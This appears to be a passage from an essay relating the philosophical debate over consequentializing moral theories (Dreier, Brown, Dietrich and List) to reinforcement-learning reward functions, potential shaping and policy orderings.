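Dreier, who defends the recipe, considers theories with dilemmas implausible, so he doesn't mind leaving them out. Martin Peterson, another defender, instead allows a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option has a better alternative. A reward function can't represent such a ranking, because returns are numbers and some policy always has the highest return.

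Agent neutrality is easier to give up. If each agent has its own ranking, Abe and Bert can both do what is best relative to themselves. Brown objects that many combined rankings then fit the verdicts, because no choice depends on how Abe's outcomes compare with Bert's. This is a problem only if "the good" has to be a single ranking. The policy ordering likewise fits many rewards, because the potentials of different starting states can take any values, and researchers treat all those rewards as one class.

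### The argument that they are one theory

Many consequentializers don't want the two theories to be the same. Portmore finds it attractive that it is always permissible to bring about the outcome one ought to prefer, and he hopes to combine this idea with verdicts that people can accept. Schroeder points out that this aim conflicts with Dreier's, because a theory can't be more plausible than itself. Others, such as Seth Lazar, consequentialize in order to apply decision theory to a ban when the agent is uncertain about the facts. They can leave open whether the theories are the same.

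Dreier's argument for sameness has two premises:

1. Nothing matters in a moral theory except its verdicts.
2. Every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible case.

The theory and its counterpart therefore differ only in notation, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit do. One can similarly turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by assuming that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximizes happiness, so the argument doesn't favour consequentialism. Dreier accepts that theories can be rewritten in both directions.

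Brown illustrates a worry about the whole argument with a painter who has to paint a red house blue. The painter builds a blue replica next door, but the original is still red. Likewise, building a consequentialist counterpart might leave the original theory unchanged. Brown suggests that consequentializers can answer by defining "the good" as whatever an agent ought to maximize. The original theory then already implies the counterpart's ranking, though "good" may no longer have its ordinary meaning.

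### Verdicts and reasons

The usual objection to the premise that only verdicts matter is that moral theories also explain why an act is right. Portmore observes that a utilitarian, a Kantian and a contractualist could reach the same verdict on every act and still give different explanations.

Dietrich and List (2017) formalize this distinction in *What Matters and How it Matters*. They represent a theory's verdicts by a function that gives the permitted options in each situation. They represent its reasons by a list of the properties that matter in each situation and a relation that determines which sets of properties outweigh which. An option is permitted if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every alternative.

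Reasons determine verdicts, but different reasons can lead to the same verdicts. For example, ethical egoism, the view that everyone should pursue their own welfare, has two versions that give the same verdict in every case. In one, Anna's welfare matters when Anna chooses and Ben's when Ben chooses, so what matters changes with the agent. In the other, the same property matters for everyone, namely being the welfare of whoever is choosing.

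Dietrich and List compare this to a problem in science that the philosopher W. V. Quine described, in which several theories fit the same observations. Instrumentalists think the choice between them matters little, because a theory only has to fit what we observe. Realists think at most one of the theories can be true.

Dreier's position resembles instrumentalism. He imagines two people who both want more equality. One calls equality a good feature of outcomes, and the other denies this but says equality helps make an act right. Since equality plays the same part in both views, he thinks they would soon see that they had nothing to disagree about. He suspects this is true in general, because we have no concept of a good outcome apart from the concept of what we should choose.

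Schroeder replies with a theory that Robert Nozick discussed. It requires agents to maximize the happiness of all living beings but forbids them to sacrifice a human for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one being's gain can offset another's loss, whereas the ban only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory therefore has a reason to call happiness good and label the ban separately, so the choice of words isn't arbitrary. This answers Dreier's claim about goodness, but it doesn't show that the separate label ever changes what anyone should do.

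A difference in reasons can matter when someone changes their mind about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a utilitarian with a believer who thinks that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills the greatest happiness. The two agree about every act, but if the believer became convinced that God willed torture, they would have to conclude that torture was right, while the utilitarian would not. Dreier could reply that this is a verdict on a further case, so the two never agreed about all cases. But if God is necessarily good, that case is impossible, and the two differ only in what they would conclude from a false belief.

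### Which cases count

The other premise requires the same verdicts in every possible case. Requiring agreement only in actual cases would be too weak, since a theory that permits forgery and one that forbids it agree as long as nobody has a chance to forge anything. But "possible" can also be understood more or less broadly.

Brown counts every combination of an agent and a finite set of possible worlds as a choice situation, even if the agent never existed in some of those worlds. He admits that this is ungenerous to consequentializers. If he counted only worlds the agent could choose, two agents might never face the same alternatives, in which case agent neutrality would hold automatically and the theory about Abe's promise would no longer violate it.

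The result also depends on how finely we describe the options. In an example from Amartya Sen, a polite guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. If there is a big, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take the medium one. Once the big slice is gone, the medium one is the biggest and the guest must leave it. No ranking of the slices alone gives both verdicts, but a ranking can if it treats "medium, with a bigger slice on the table" as a separate option.

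Dietrich and List show that this move always works if it goes far enough. If every option includes a description of the whole situation, no option ever occurs twice, so a ranking can fit any verdicts. But such a ranking only repeats the verdicts, and is as empty as the form of potential shaping was in the token process of language models. The descriptions still need some detail because, as Wolfgang Schwarz notes, people care whether taking a biscuit is polite, which isn't a property of the biscuit itself.

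### From theories to rewards

We can apply this debate to rewards by treating policies as the options. If every policy is available, the verdict is the set of optimal policies. The verdicts on each pair of policies give the whole policy ordering, just as Brown's proof recovers a ranking of worlds from pairs. Two rewards that both rank telling the truth first but rank dodging and lying differently have the same optimal policy, but they give different verdicts when telling the truth is unavailable. Someone who identifies a theory with its verdicts on all sets of options should therefore identify an objective with the policy ordering. By that standard, r and its two rewrites are one objective as long as the records are accurate.

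Choosing a range of cases corresponds to choosing between one environment and all of them. The reward under r depends on whether the act is a truth, while the reward under the arrival rewrite depends on whether the next record is "told". These two properties can differ only if a record can be false, and when records can be forged, the verdicts differ too. So the difference in reasons between r and the arrival rewrite is also a difference in verdicts over a wider range of cases. The arrival and delayed rewrites have a better claim to differ only in notation, since they have the same optimal policies under all dynamics. However, their verdicts also differ if the discount changes.

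The philosophers' construction isn't vulnerable to forgery in this way, because its outcomes contain the act itself and not just a trace of it, as the augmented state does. A next state that included the act by definition would be a closer match, since no agent could falsify it.

A ranking of outcomes doesn't always settle whether a particular act is right. In Frank Jackson's example, the result is wonderful if a man raises both arms, acceptable if he raises neither, and dreadful if he raises only the left. He could raise both, but if he raises the left, he will not in fact raise the right. Some philosophers conclude that he shouldn't raise the left arm, and others that he should, because doing so is part of the best option. Reinforcement learning has a related distinction for sequences of acts. The Q-function of the agent's own policy evaluates an act by what the agent will do afterwards,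 and the optimal Q-function evaluates it by the best the agent could do afterwards.

### Causes and justifications

The comparison with moral theories fails when a reward is used to train a system. A moral theory's reasons justify an act to someone who asks why they should do it. A training reward changes the numbers inside a learner, and two rewards that justify the same policies can change those numbers differently. A greedy learner settled on honesty under r but could end up alternating between telling the truth and lying under the delayed rewrite. Ethics has a similar distinction between what makes an act right and how an agent should decide what to do. Brown's example is falling asleep, which is harder when people aim at it directly. But that distinction concerns a person who already understands the goal, whereas a training reward helps determine what the learner will pursue.

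Different reasons can also have identical effects, as with r and the arrival rewrite while the file of records is locked. The designer may have wanted honest answers or honest records, but the training signal is the same in both cases.
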